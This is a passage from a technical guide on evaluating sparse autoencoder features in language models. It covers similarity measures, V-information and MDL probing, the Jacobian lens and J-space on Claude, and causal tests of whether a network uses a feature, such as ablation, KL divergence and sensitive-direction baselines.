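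The model's output is the simplest way to judge whether two inputs are alike without relying on a person. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment that followed the path between two prompts' activations after the first layer, as in the earlier check for a continuum. The output stayed nearly constant over wide regions and changed sharply at their borders. Untrained models had no such regions, and the borders sharpened as training progressed. Two inputs in the same region are alike, but only in a coarse sense, because many unrelated texts lead to the same next word.

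The weights offer a finer measure. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's loss on input *x*, which lists how a small change in each weight would change that loss. The similarity of two inputs is then the cosine of their gradients:

similarity(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

If the network relies on the same weights in the same way for both inputs, the cosine should be high. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses this to group next-token predictions and finds many coherent clusters, but calls the method crude. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) likewise defines similarity by how easily the network can tell two inputs apart. Such measures can disagree sharply with ordinary ones, such as embedding similarity. On 500 sentence pairs run through Llama 2 7B, *GradientSpace* (2025) found that embedding similarity poorly predicted gradient similarity.

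In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested image and sound networks by building inputs whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a real image or recording. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still recognise some of the inputs matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them into 16 classes at close to chance. If the networks' own standard of similarity is the right one, a human judge would have wrongly rejected nearly all of the deep-layer inputs as unrelated.

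But the answer depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from an original while the network still treats them alike. When the search used the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks could classify the resulting images far more accurately than the noise-like ones, even though the new images were further from the original. A network evidently treats many inputs as equivalent, and each method finds different ones. Noise-like inputs may also be a poor guide to how the network handles its normal inputs.

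None of these works used its measure to score the sensitivity of SAE features, but doing so would take little extra work. An evaluator would take a feature's activating texts, use one of the measures to find their nearest neighbours in a large collection of text, and count how many activate the feature. The collection must be real text to avoid the problem of noise-like inputs. The chance level is the feature's ordinary activation frequency, so a feature that is active on 1% of texts and on 30% of the neighbours scores 30 times chance. The evaluator should also test other features with the same frequency on the same neighbours, because any feature related to the topic will beat chance.

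A low score would still be ambiguous. The network may treat two texts alike because of some other feature they share, and later layers discard information that the feature being tested carries. The score would be most useful alongside one from generated texts. A feature that scores badly on generated texts but well on the network's own neighbours may well follow a rule that people haven't recognised.

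## Testing accessibility: how easily can the information be read?

How easily information can be read from an activation depends on the function used to read it, so an evaluator first has to choose that function. It can be any function that takes an activation and returns a prediction, such as a linear probe, a small neural network or the later layers of the network itself.

### Why mutual information is the wrong measure

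The standard measure of how much X reveals about Y is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to show the problem with this. Suppose someone encrypts a message with RSA, a scheme in which the encryption key is public. With unlimited computing power, a reader could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the answer to any question about the message, such as whether it mentions a date. But an ordinary language-processing program can answer the question from the plain text and learns almost nothing from the encrypted text.

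The same problem arises in neural networks. Each layer computes its activations from the input text, so by the data processing inequality, no activation can have more mutual information with a property of the text than the text itself has. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure the improvement when a network turns a long passage into an activation from which a single dot product gives the topic.

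### V-information

Xu and colleagues propose V-information, which measures the same reduction in uncertainty for a fixed family of readers, V. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, either after seeing X or without it. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, so a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. The definitions are:

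H_V(Y) = the lowest average loss that readers in V can reach without X

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average loss that readers in V can reach with X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must include readers that ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For linear readers that predict a number with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals the variance that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor.

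Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. We could ask whether a is positive, or whether a and b have the same sign. Without the activation, the answer to either question is equally likely to be yes or no, so encoding it takes 1 bit.

| Question | Mutual information | Linear reader | Reader that can multiply a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a positive? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
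| Do a and b have the same sign? | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The linear reader fails on the second question because its score is w₁a + w₂b + c. Its scores for the two matching inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two mismatched inputs. No choice of weights can give the matching inputs a higher average score, so the best it can do is predict 50% every time. If the next layer multiplies a by b and stores the product, a linear reader at that layer recovers the full bit. The multiplication makes the information usable without adding any, so V-information rises while mutual information stays the same.

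Most real readers recover some of the information but not all of it. A reader that is 90% confident in its answer and right nine times in ten has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so on a question with two equally likely answers it recovers 0.53 bits. To estimate V-information, an evaluator trains a reader on one set of activations and measures its loss on another.

### Counting the examples a reader needs

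Two activations can allow the same final loss even though a reader needs a hundred examples to learn from one and a hundred thousand to learn from the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this cost. They treat probing as a problem of sending labels. A sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the score is the number of bits needed to send all the labels. In their simplest version, the online code:

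1. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on ever larger blocks until every label has been sent.

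The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, in blocks ending at the 100th, 200th, 400th and 800th. The first block takes 1 bit per label. With one set of activations, the probe's loss is 0.2 bits per label on the second block and 0.1 on the last two, for a total of 100 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 180 bits. With another set, the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 100 + 90 + 120 + 40 = 350 bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the second set takes almost twice as many bits because the probe needs more labels to learn the pattern.

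Voita and Titov used this to address a problem that Hewitt and Liang had raised a year earlier. A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising, in which case we learn little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only memorise the labels. They judged a probe by how much more accurate it was on the real task than on the control task.

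Voita and Titov repeated this for part-of-speech tags on ELMo, an early language model, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the probe's accuracy and its code length, which is in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
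| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the activations encode random tags better than grammar. Code lengths were correctly shorter for the real tags at every layer. They were also stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy varied. A second version of the method, which directly includes the length of the code for the probe's weights, gave similar results.

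These experiments used human labels, but the method doesn't need them. An evaluator can instead label each token by whether the feature is active on it. For the control, the evaluator gives each distinct word a random on-or-off label that is "on" as often as the feature is active. If the random labels are no harder to learn, the probe may be memorising words.

### Choosing the family of readers

A low score for one family may only mean that the family is too restricted, so each choice of family is an assumption about how the network stores information. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the family from a principle. They imagine two networks that give identical output scores on every input. Under mild conditions, they prove that an affine transformation relates the networks' final activations:

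h′ = Ah + b

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. The two networks behave identically, so a property that counts as accessible in one should count as accessible in the other. That requires a family in which every reader of h has an equivalent reader of h′.

Linear readers meet this requirement, but a reader restricted to a few neurons doesn't, because it fails when a rotation spreads a property from one neuron over several. Lee and Kondor tested a similar restriction with a reader limited to 50 products of neuron values. After a random affine transformation, this reader did far worse than always predicting the average.

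They also prove that if the readers form a finite-dimensional linear space (so any weighted sum of two readers is also in the family), the only families that pass are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear readers have degree 1. Degree-2 readers can also use products of pairs of entries, which are needed to answer the same-sign question. In a 64-dimensional version of that question, linear readers were right 50.1% of the time and degree-2 readers 100%.

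The principle doesn't determine which degree of reader to use, and degree-2 readers have so many weights that they overfit easily. One test measured how well readers could tell whether a subject and verb agree, given separate scores for the two words. For the language model Pythia-410M, a linear reader reached 0.755, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full degree-2 reader reached 0.872, and one restricted to a single product of two linear scores reached 0.955. Lee and Kondor designed this task to require a product, so the results show that such readers can help, but not how often reading real features requires them.

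Even when rescaling the activations doesn't change which functions a family of probes can express, it can change the result of training. This happens because a common penalty on large weights favours properties stored along high-variance directions. Whitening removes this effect by shifting and rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance.

### Whether linear readers stand in for later layers

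Researchers often use linear readers to find out what the rest of the network can read. Later attention heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, and the final step from activation to output scores is linear apart from a normalisation. So if a linear reader can recover a property, a later component could pick it up in a single step.

But a layer in the middle of a network may have dozens of layers after it, and they can compute products and other nonlinear functions, so the same-sign question would be easy for them. Lee and Kondor's proof covers only the final activations, and they acknowledge that middle layers may follow weaker or different symmetries and so need richer readers. Linear readers can also overstate what later layers use, since the network may not use all the information that is readable.

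An evaluator can measure linear V-information at the layer under test and at each later layer. If a property is not linearly readable at layer 5 but is at layer 8, the layers in between have decoded it, so the linear reader at layer 5 missed information that the network could extract. If the property never becomes linearly readable, the evaluator can try degree-2 readers and small neural networks. The evaluator should report a score for each family, because the amount of accessible information depends on the reader.

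### Targets that need no human labels

V-information works for any target Y, so an evaluator can take the target from the network. The three obvious choices each have a problem.

A linear reader can recover an SAE feature's activity at the feature's own layer by construction, because the SAE's encoder is linear apart from its threshold. The same is true of any random direction with a threshold, so the test is informative only at a different layer or token position. V-information is best reported as a share of the feature's entropy, because rare features have little uncertainty to remove. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens has an entropy of 0.081 bits per token. If a reader three layers later has a loss of 0.020 bits per token, it has recovered about 75% of that entropy.

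One way to test accessibility is to predict a later layer's activation from the feature's value and measure the variance explained. In a transformer, this score is inflated because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, which carries the original activation forward. The evaluator should therefore predict the difference between the later and earlier activations, which is what the layers in between added. The evaluator should also compare the score with the scores for a random direction and for another feature that is active equally often.

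The reader can use the feature to predict the network's own probabilities for the next token. The score is the drop in loss compared with a reader that ignores the feature. This score misses features that affect only outputs several tokens later, so the evaluator should include later outputs too.

### Passive probes

Fitted probes also make it hard to track a network through training. If the score goes up, the network may have changed, or the probe may have been fitted to exploit it in a new way. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) avoids fitting by using 256 random directions that are drawn before training and never changed. Each passive probe is the dot product of one direction with the activation, so any change in its relationship to the target must come from the network.

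Their target was each example's eventual difficulty, measured by the fully trained network's error on it. They trained five networks on each of three image tasks: estimating the angles of surfaces, sorting images into 100 classes and filling in a missing patch. The table gives the squared correlation with difficulty at the start and end of training. The fitted probes are linear. The last column is the fitted probe's score at the end of training divided by the number of dimensions, which is the score to expect from a random direction if the activations varied equally in all directions.

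| Task | Passive probes | Fitted probes | Expected from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angles | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 | 0.0015 |
| Classification | 0.0019 → 0.0023 | 0.011 → 0.189 | 0.0010 |
| Missing patch | 0.0007 → 0.0048 | 0.062 → 0.201 | 0.0010 |

In classification, accuracy rose from 1% to 71% and the fitted probe improved greatly, but the passive probes barely changed, so the information had become available mainly to a probe fitted to find it. For surface angles, the passive probes did about 18 times better than the equal-variance calculation predicts, which suggests that difficulty lay along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Passive probes therefore measure how prominent a property is in the activations' overall variation. A property stored in one low-variance direction would score close to zero even if the network relied on it.

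A stricter version removes from both the activations and the random directions everything that the final layer's weights can detect. The correlation for the missing-patch task still rose from 0.0007 to 0.0086, so the part of the activations that the output layer does not use carried information about difficulty.

Calculating the error requires the correct surface angle, class or patch, so this target needs labels even though the probes do not. An evaluator could replace the error with the uncertainty of the network's output or a feature's activity at a later layer. The effects are also small. Even for surface angles, a single passive probe explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty on new images after a simple nonlinear adjustment.

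### The Jacobian lens

An evaluator may care most about what the network itself can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It is the method behind J-space, the part of Claude's representations that earlier came up as a limit on verbal descriptions. The idea is to replace all the later layers with one matrix that describes their average effect. For a layer ℓ, the matrix is

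J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the shift in the final activation caused by a small change at layer ℓ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on a sample of ordinary text. The researchers used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate the derivatives for each passage.
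3. Average them over positions and passages to get J_ℓ.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the network's usual final normalisation and its unembedding, the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle-layer activation, without the matrix J_ℓ. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the unembedding scores "spider" by the first and "ant" by the second. If the later layers swap the two numbers, the activation (0, 2) becomes (2, 0) and leads to "spider". The logit lens would give "ant", but the J-lens gives "spider" because J_ℓ includes the swap.

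Averaging over contexts separates the network's general tendency to produce a word from its use of the activation in one passage. But averaging can also hide effects that differ between contexts. If a direction makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens misses the effect even though the network responds to the direction every time.

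Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, a linear map trained at each layer to match the network's final predictions. They used prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such as the animal in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens was best at finding the intermediate word on all six sets of prompts, and ten passages of text were enough to put it ahead. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token but the worst at finding intermediate words, because it tended to give the final answer instead. On prompts with several reasoning steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction for either of the other lenses. A linear map trained to predict the output can therefore differ greatly from a linear approximation of the later layers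 that produce it.

### What Claude can read from J-space

Each token in the vocabulary gives one J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can span the whole activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more vectors typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding random directions did. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

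Two experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested how much depends on that small part. In the first, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. The researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it and subtracting an average over other concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space part and the remainder, swapped one concept for another along each part separately, and checked whether the output changed to match.

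| What the researchers exchanged | Swapped-in item reached the top 5 answers | Answer to the multi-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15% in the second. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the first experiment and to 6% in the second. Ranking the parts by variance would have put the less important one first.

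The first experiment is partly circular because the lens selects directions by their effect on the words the model produces. The multi-step questions are stronger evidence because the intermediate word never appears in the output. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. These swaps also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the "spider" vector is unlikely to have simply contained the answer.

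One vector can also serve several purposes. The researchers swapped the argument in prompts that applied 16 different functions to it, for example replacing France with China in questions about the capital and the language. The matching answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Small numbers, for example, swapped poorly, possibly because the network represents them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

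Another experiment shows that the task can change what is accessible. The researchers gave the model a passage with line breaks at a regular width. To continue it, the model had to track the length of each line, and it broke lines in about the right place. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the J-lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters the line had, number tokens appeared at 20 positions. The model answered 46, and after the swap it answered 65. The pattern held over 11 passages. The network had the count in both cases, but it put the count into J-space only when a question required it. A feature with a low J-lens score on one task may therefore still be accessible on another.

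In the J-space blocking experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions was essentially unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

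### Replies to the J-space results

The researchers took the idea for their tests from global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it at once. Anthropic invited Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues to comment on the results. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that J-space picks out something significant inside models, but warns that analysis done after seeing the results is easy to overinterpret.

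Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, question the figure of 25 active concepts. The lens can express a concept only through tokens, so one idea may register as several related words and inflate the count. Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in J-space at a time, and one or two at any layer. But after the model read a few animal names, J-space held nearly a whole family of animal words, including some the model hadn't read yet.

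The online article *J-Space* (2026) describes a small test on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "Spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. This is only one prompt, and the article notes that such lists look convincing partly because people already know the answer they are looking for.

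### The vocabulary brings human words back

The J-lens needs no labelled data, but its output is a list of tokens, and the vocabulary comes from text people wrote. A concept with no single token is hard to see. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two words, and "blackmail" appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognise. The list for a feature that matches no human category would fall into this group.

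The researchers tried two extensions of the J-lens that widen its vocabulary. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word, and the researchers averaged the activations at that point. On questions whose intermediate step was a word of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got sharply worse as the words got longer. The oracle lens uses additional models trained to produce short phrases, and it explained 31% of the variance in whitened activations. Both extensions still require every concept to have a description in words.

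*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-lens vectors of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, and that this extends to video models. A rotation preserves angles, so concepts relate to one another in similar ways across the models even though their directions differ. This comparison, too, covers only concepts that have a token.

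An evaluator can avoid this by stopping before the unembedding, since J_ℓ involves no words. For a feature with direction *d*, the length of J_ℓ d measures how far a small step along the feature moves the final activation on average. Comparing this length with those for random directions shows whether the later layers are unusually responsive to the feature. Effects that change sign between contexts can cancel in the average, so the evaluator can instead calculate the length for each passage and then average the lengths.

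Gurnee and colleagues also used a measure that does not rely on words. They fed a single direction into the next layer's block of neurons and compared the size of the output with the typical size for random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times larger than random directions did, while the directions that individual neurons write to produced outputs close to the random level. Among SAE features, those most closely aligned with J-space produced the largest outputs. In some layers these exceeded the outputs for J-lens vectors, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures only part of what the network broadcasts. The half of the features least aligned with J-space stayed near the random level. The measure is only approximate, because real activations contain many directions at once and the block's response to one can depend on the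 others.

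## Testing use: does the network respond when the feature is changed?

Information can be easy to read from an activation and still have no effect on the output. Su and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* with an activation made of two independent numbers, (M, Z), and an output equal to the sign of Z. A probe that returns the first number recovers M perfectly, but if Z is 1, the output is positive whether M is −3 or 3. By their definition, a network uses M if setting M to different values changes the probabilities of its outputs, the same condition used earlier to identify a feature without interpreting it. A probe only reads M, so its accuracy can't show whether this condition holds. To test it, the evaluator has to change M and check whether the output probabilities change.

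### Readable information that had no effect

Probes can also detect features in language models that don't help with the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on the same type of network, trained on equally many ordinary examples, scored 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were initialized randomly instead, probe accuracy for this type of network was about 61%.

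In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical properties. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words without those directions, and without the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any directions were removed, its accuracy was about 94%.

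| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read from BERT's representations, but deleting them did not harm its predictions, whereas deleting part of speech clearly did. The dependency result is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions whichever directions are removed. The phrase-boundary result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in these tests. When the word was hidden, deleting the phrase-start directions lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions, so BERT may use them slightly in that task.

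A network can also use information that a probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the predicted count, although a probe could barely decode the count there. In the final layer, a probe decoded the count accurately, but changing the activations at those positions had no effect on the prediction. It is therefore still worth testing whether the network uses a feature that scores poorly on accessibility.

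### Changing a feature and measuring the response

Suppose feature *i* has direction dᵢ and coefficient zᵢ on the current input. An evaluator can change the activation *h* in three ways and then run the remaining layers on the result:

- **Remove the feature:** h′ = h − zᵢ dᵢ
- **Swap its value:** h′ = h + (zᵢ* − zᵢ) dᵢ, where zᵢ* is the feature's value on another input
- **Move along its direction:** h′ = h + α dᵢ, for a chosen distance α

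If h = (2, 1) and the feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 1.5, removing the feature gives (1.1, −0.2). Swapping in a coefficient of 0.5 from another input gives (1.4, 0.2). Moving h a distance of 2 along the direction gives (3.2, 2.6). Removal changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it tests only the inputs that activate it. Moving along the direction works on any input, but the evaluator has to choose the distance.

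The standard way to measure the response is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's next-token probabilities before the change, *p*, and after it, *q*:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL divergence sums over every token in the vocabulary and is 0 only if no probability has changed. Suppose the network gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and changing the feature makes them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A test of the top answer would find no effect, because the top word and its probability are the same. The KL divergence is 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

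KL divergence can be used on unnamed features because it requires no label, description or expected behaviour. Tests that edit a chosen attribute require at least one of these. For example, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests whether switching a feature on or off changes the output as the feature's description predicts. The causal editing score used on the frozen SAEs has the same requirement.

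KL divergence is also never negative, so a feature's opposite effects in different contexts can't cancel. Those effects can vary a good deal between contexts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out. However, KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not which tokens became more or less likely. It also covers only the next token, so an evaluator should add up the divergence over several later positions. An average over all text understates the effects of rare features, so it is better to average over the tokens where the feature is active and report its frequency separately.

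### Choosing a fair comparison

Almost any change to an activation alters the output a little, so the evaluator has to compare the effect of changing the feature with the effect of changing something else, which should match the feature in size, frequency and position.

The features that align most closely with a truth probe are not always the ones that most affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B judge factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would move the model's answer. The top 16 features on the two lists had only 2 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only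 on probe alignment and 1% for 16 random features. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" answer every time.

However, the random features came from the whole dictionary, and most SAE features are inactive on any given input. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so the 1% is a weak baseline. Inactivity may also partly explain why the 6% is low. When the researchers considered activity in choosing features that contribute to the probe's score, removing 16 of them flipped 17.6% of the answers. On held-out statements, the gap between the two original groups was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

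A fairer control uses features that are active about as often, with coefficients of similar size. The control in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) is stricter, changing only the direction. At each token where the feature is active, the researchers calculate the length of its contribution, ‖zᵢ dᵢ‖, and add a vector of that length along the direction of another SAE feature. They repeat this with 20 other features. They use feature directions because directions drawn uniformly at random from the whole space are nearly at right angles to the region where activations lie, and might disrupt the network for that reason alone.

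The evaluator may also want to compare how interventions affect a named outcome. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adjusts the strength of each intervention until they all cause the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences. This equalises the general disturbance, but the interventions may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

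The choice of random directions once changed the conclusion of a line of research. In 2024, Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and found that the predictions changed far more than when he moved the activations the same distance in random directions. He called the SAE's errors pathological, because errors that were just noise should have had about the same effect as the random movement.

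Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the difference to the baseline. Gurnee's random directions were spread evenly over the space and so ignored the covariance of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier tried to correct for this by drawing a random activation *r* with the mean and covariance of real ones and moving from the original activation *x* towards it. But the direction r − x contains −x, so the movement also removes part of the original. For example, going halfway from (10, 0) to (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which halves the first number. Lee and Heimersheim instead used r₁ − r₂, the difference between two random activations, which doesn't involve *x*.

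They moved the activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small along each kind of direction, by distances of up to 101 (two real activations are about 82 apart on average), and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. Directions containing −x had larger effects than the new baseline, and evenly spread directions had smaller ones. SAE errors at layer 6 were about as damaging as the new baseline. At other layers they were sometimes more damaging and sometimes less, so the new baseline explains most of the puzzle but not all of it. The errors are still harmful, since random movement with this covariance does real damage.

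SAE features look less special when compared with the same baseline. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the directions of features that were inactive on the passage. Every SAE's features had more effect than evenly spread directions, but some SAEs' features had more effect than the baseline and others had less, depending on the SAE's design and its L0. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects, though Daniel Lee (2024), a longer write-up of the experiments, notes that these features may align better with the directions in which activations vary most. SAEs trained to preserve the network's output did not have more influential features than ordinary ones.

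These experiments also relied on averages, which hide the shape of the response. GPT-2's activations sit on plateaus, the stable regions discussed earlier as a measure of similarity. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features had no such plateaus around them, even when their statistics were realistic. Matching those statistics was therefore not enough to make the artificial activations behave like real ones.

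### Sensitive directions in larger models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used plateaus to test whether six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters are more sensitive to a candidate direction than to mixtures of two candidates. Theory suggests that they should be. A network that computes with overlapping features has to respond to each feature while suppressing the interference between them, and a mixture resembles interference.

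1. Take an activation at layer 2 and rotate it towards a direction, keeping its length the same.
2. Increase the angle until the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved by a set amount.
3. Repeat for another direction, and for mixtures of the two.
4. Fit the exponent *p* in (x / s₁)^p + (y / s₂)^p = 1.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the distances to the threshold along each direction alone, and *x* and *y* are how far the mixture has moved along each direction when it reaches the threshold. If *p* = 2, a mixture reaches the threshold at the same distance as a pure direction, once each direction is rescaled by its own threshold distance. If *p* is larger, the mixture has to go further, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

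| Directions | Average *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for a large effect on later activations | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Spread evenly over the space | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The candidates all scored above 2, while the controls stayed close to 2, including the differences between random activations, which inherit the covariance of real ones. The effect is small, however. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the distance is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 4% at p = 2.28. The SAE result also covers only the 33 most active features of one SAE on Gemma-2-9B. On the other five models, the researchers tested only the concept directions, which come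 from matched prompts and so depend on human categories.

A low exponent doesn't rule a feature out. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise *p*, the researchers found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

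### Features that track the input but change nothing

Some features follow the input closely, but changing them doesn't change the network's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. They fixed this feature at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value, then let the model continue. Four example strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many at every setting.

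A feature for adjectives in a simple fragment of English gave a similar result. Fixing it at a range of values hardly changed the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

These features correlate with the input but don't have the expected effect. However, Menon and colleagues checked for outcomes that a person would predict from the feature's description, so they could have missed other effects. Measuring the KL divergence would have covered those too. The model may also keep another copy of the count.

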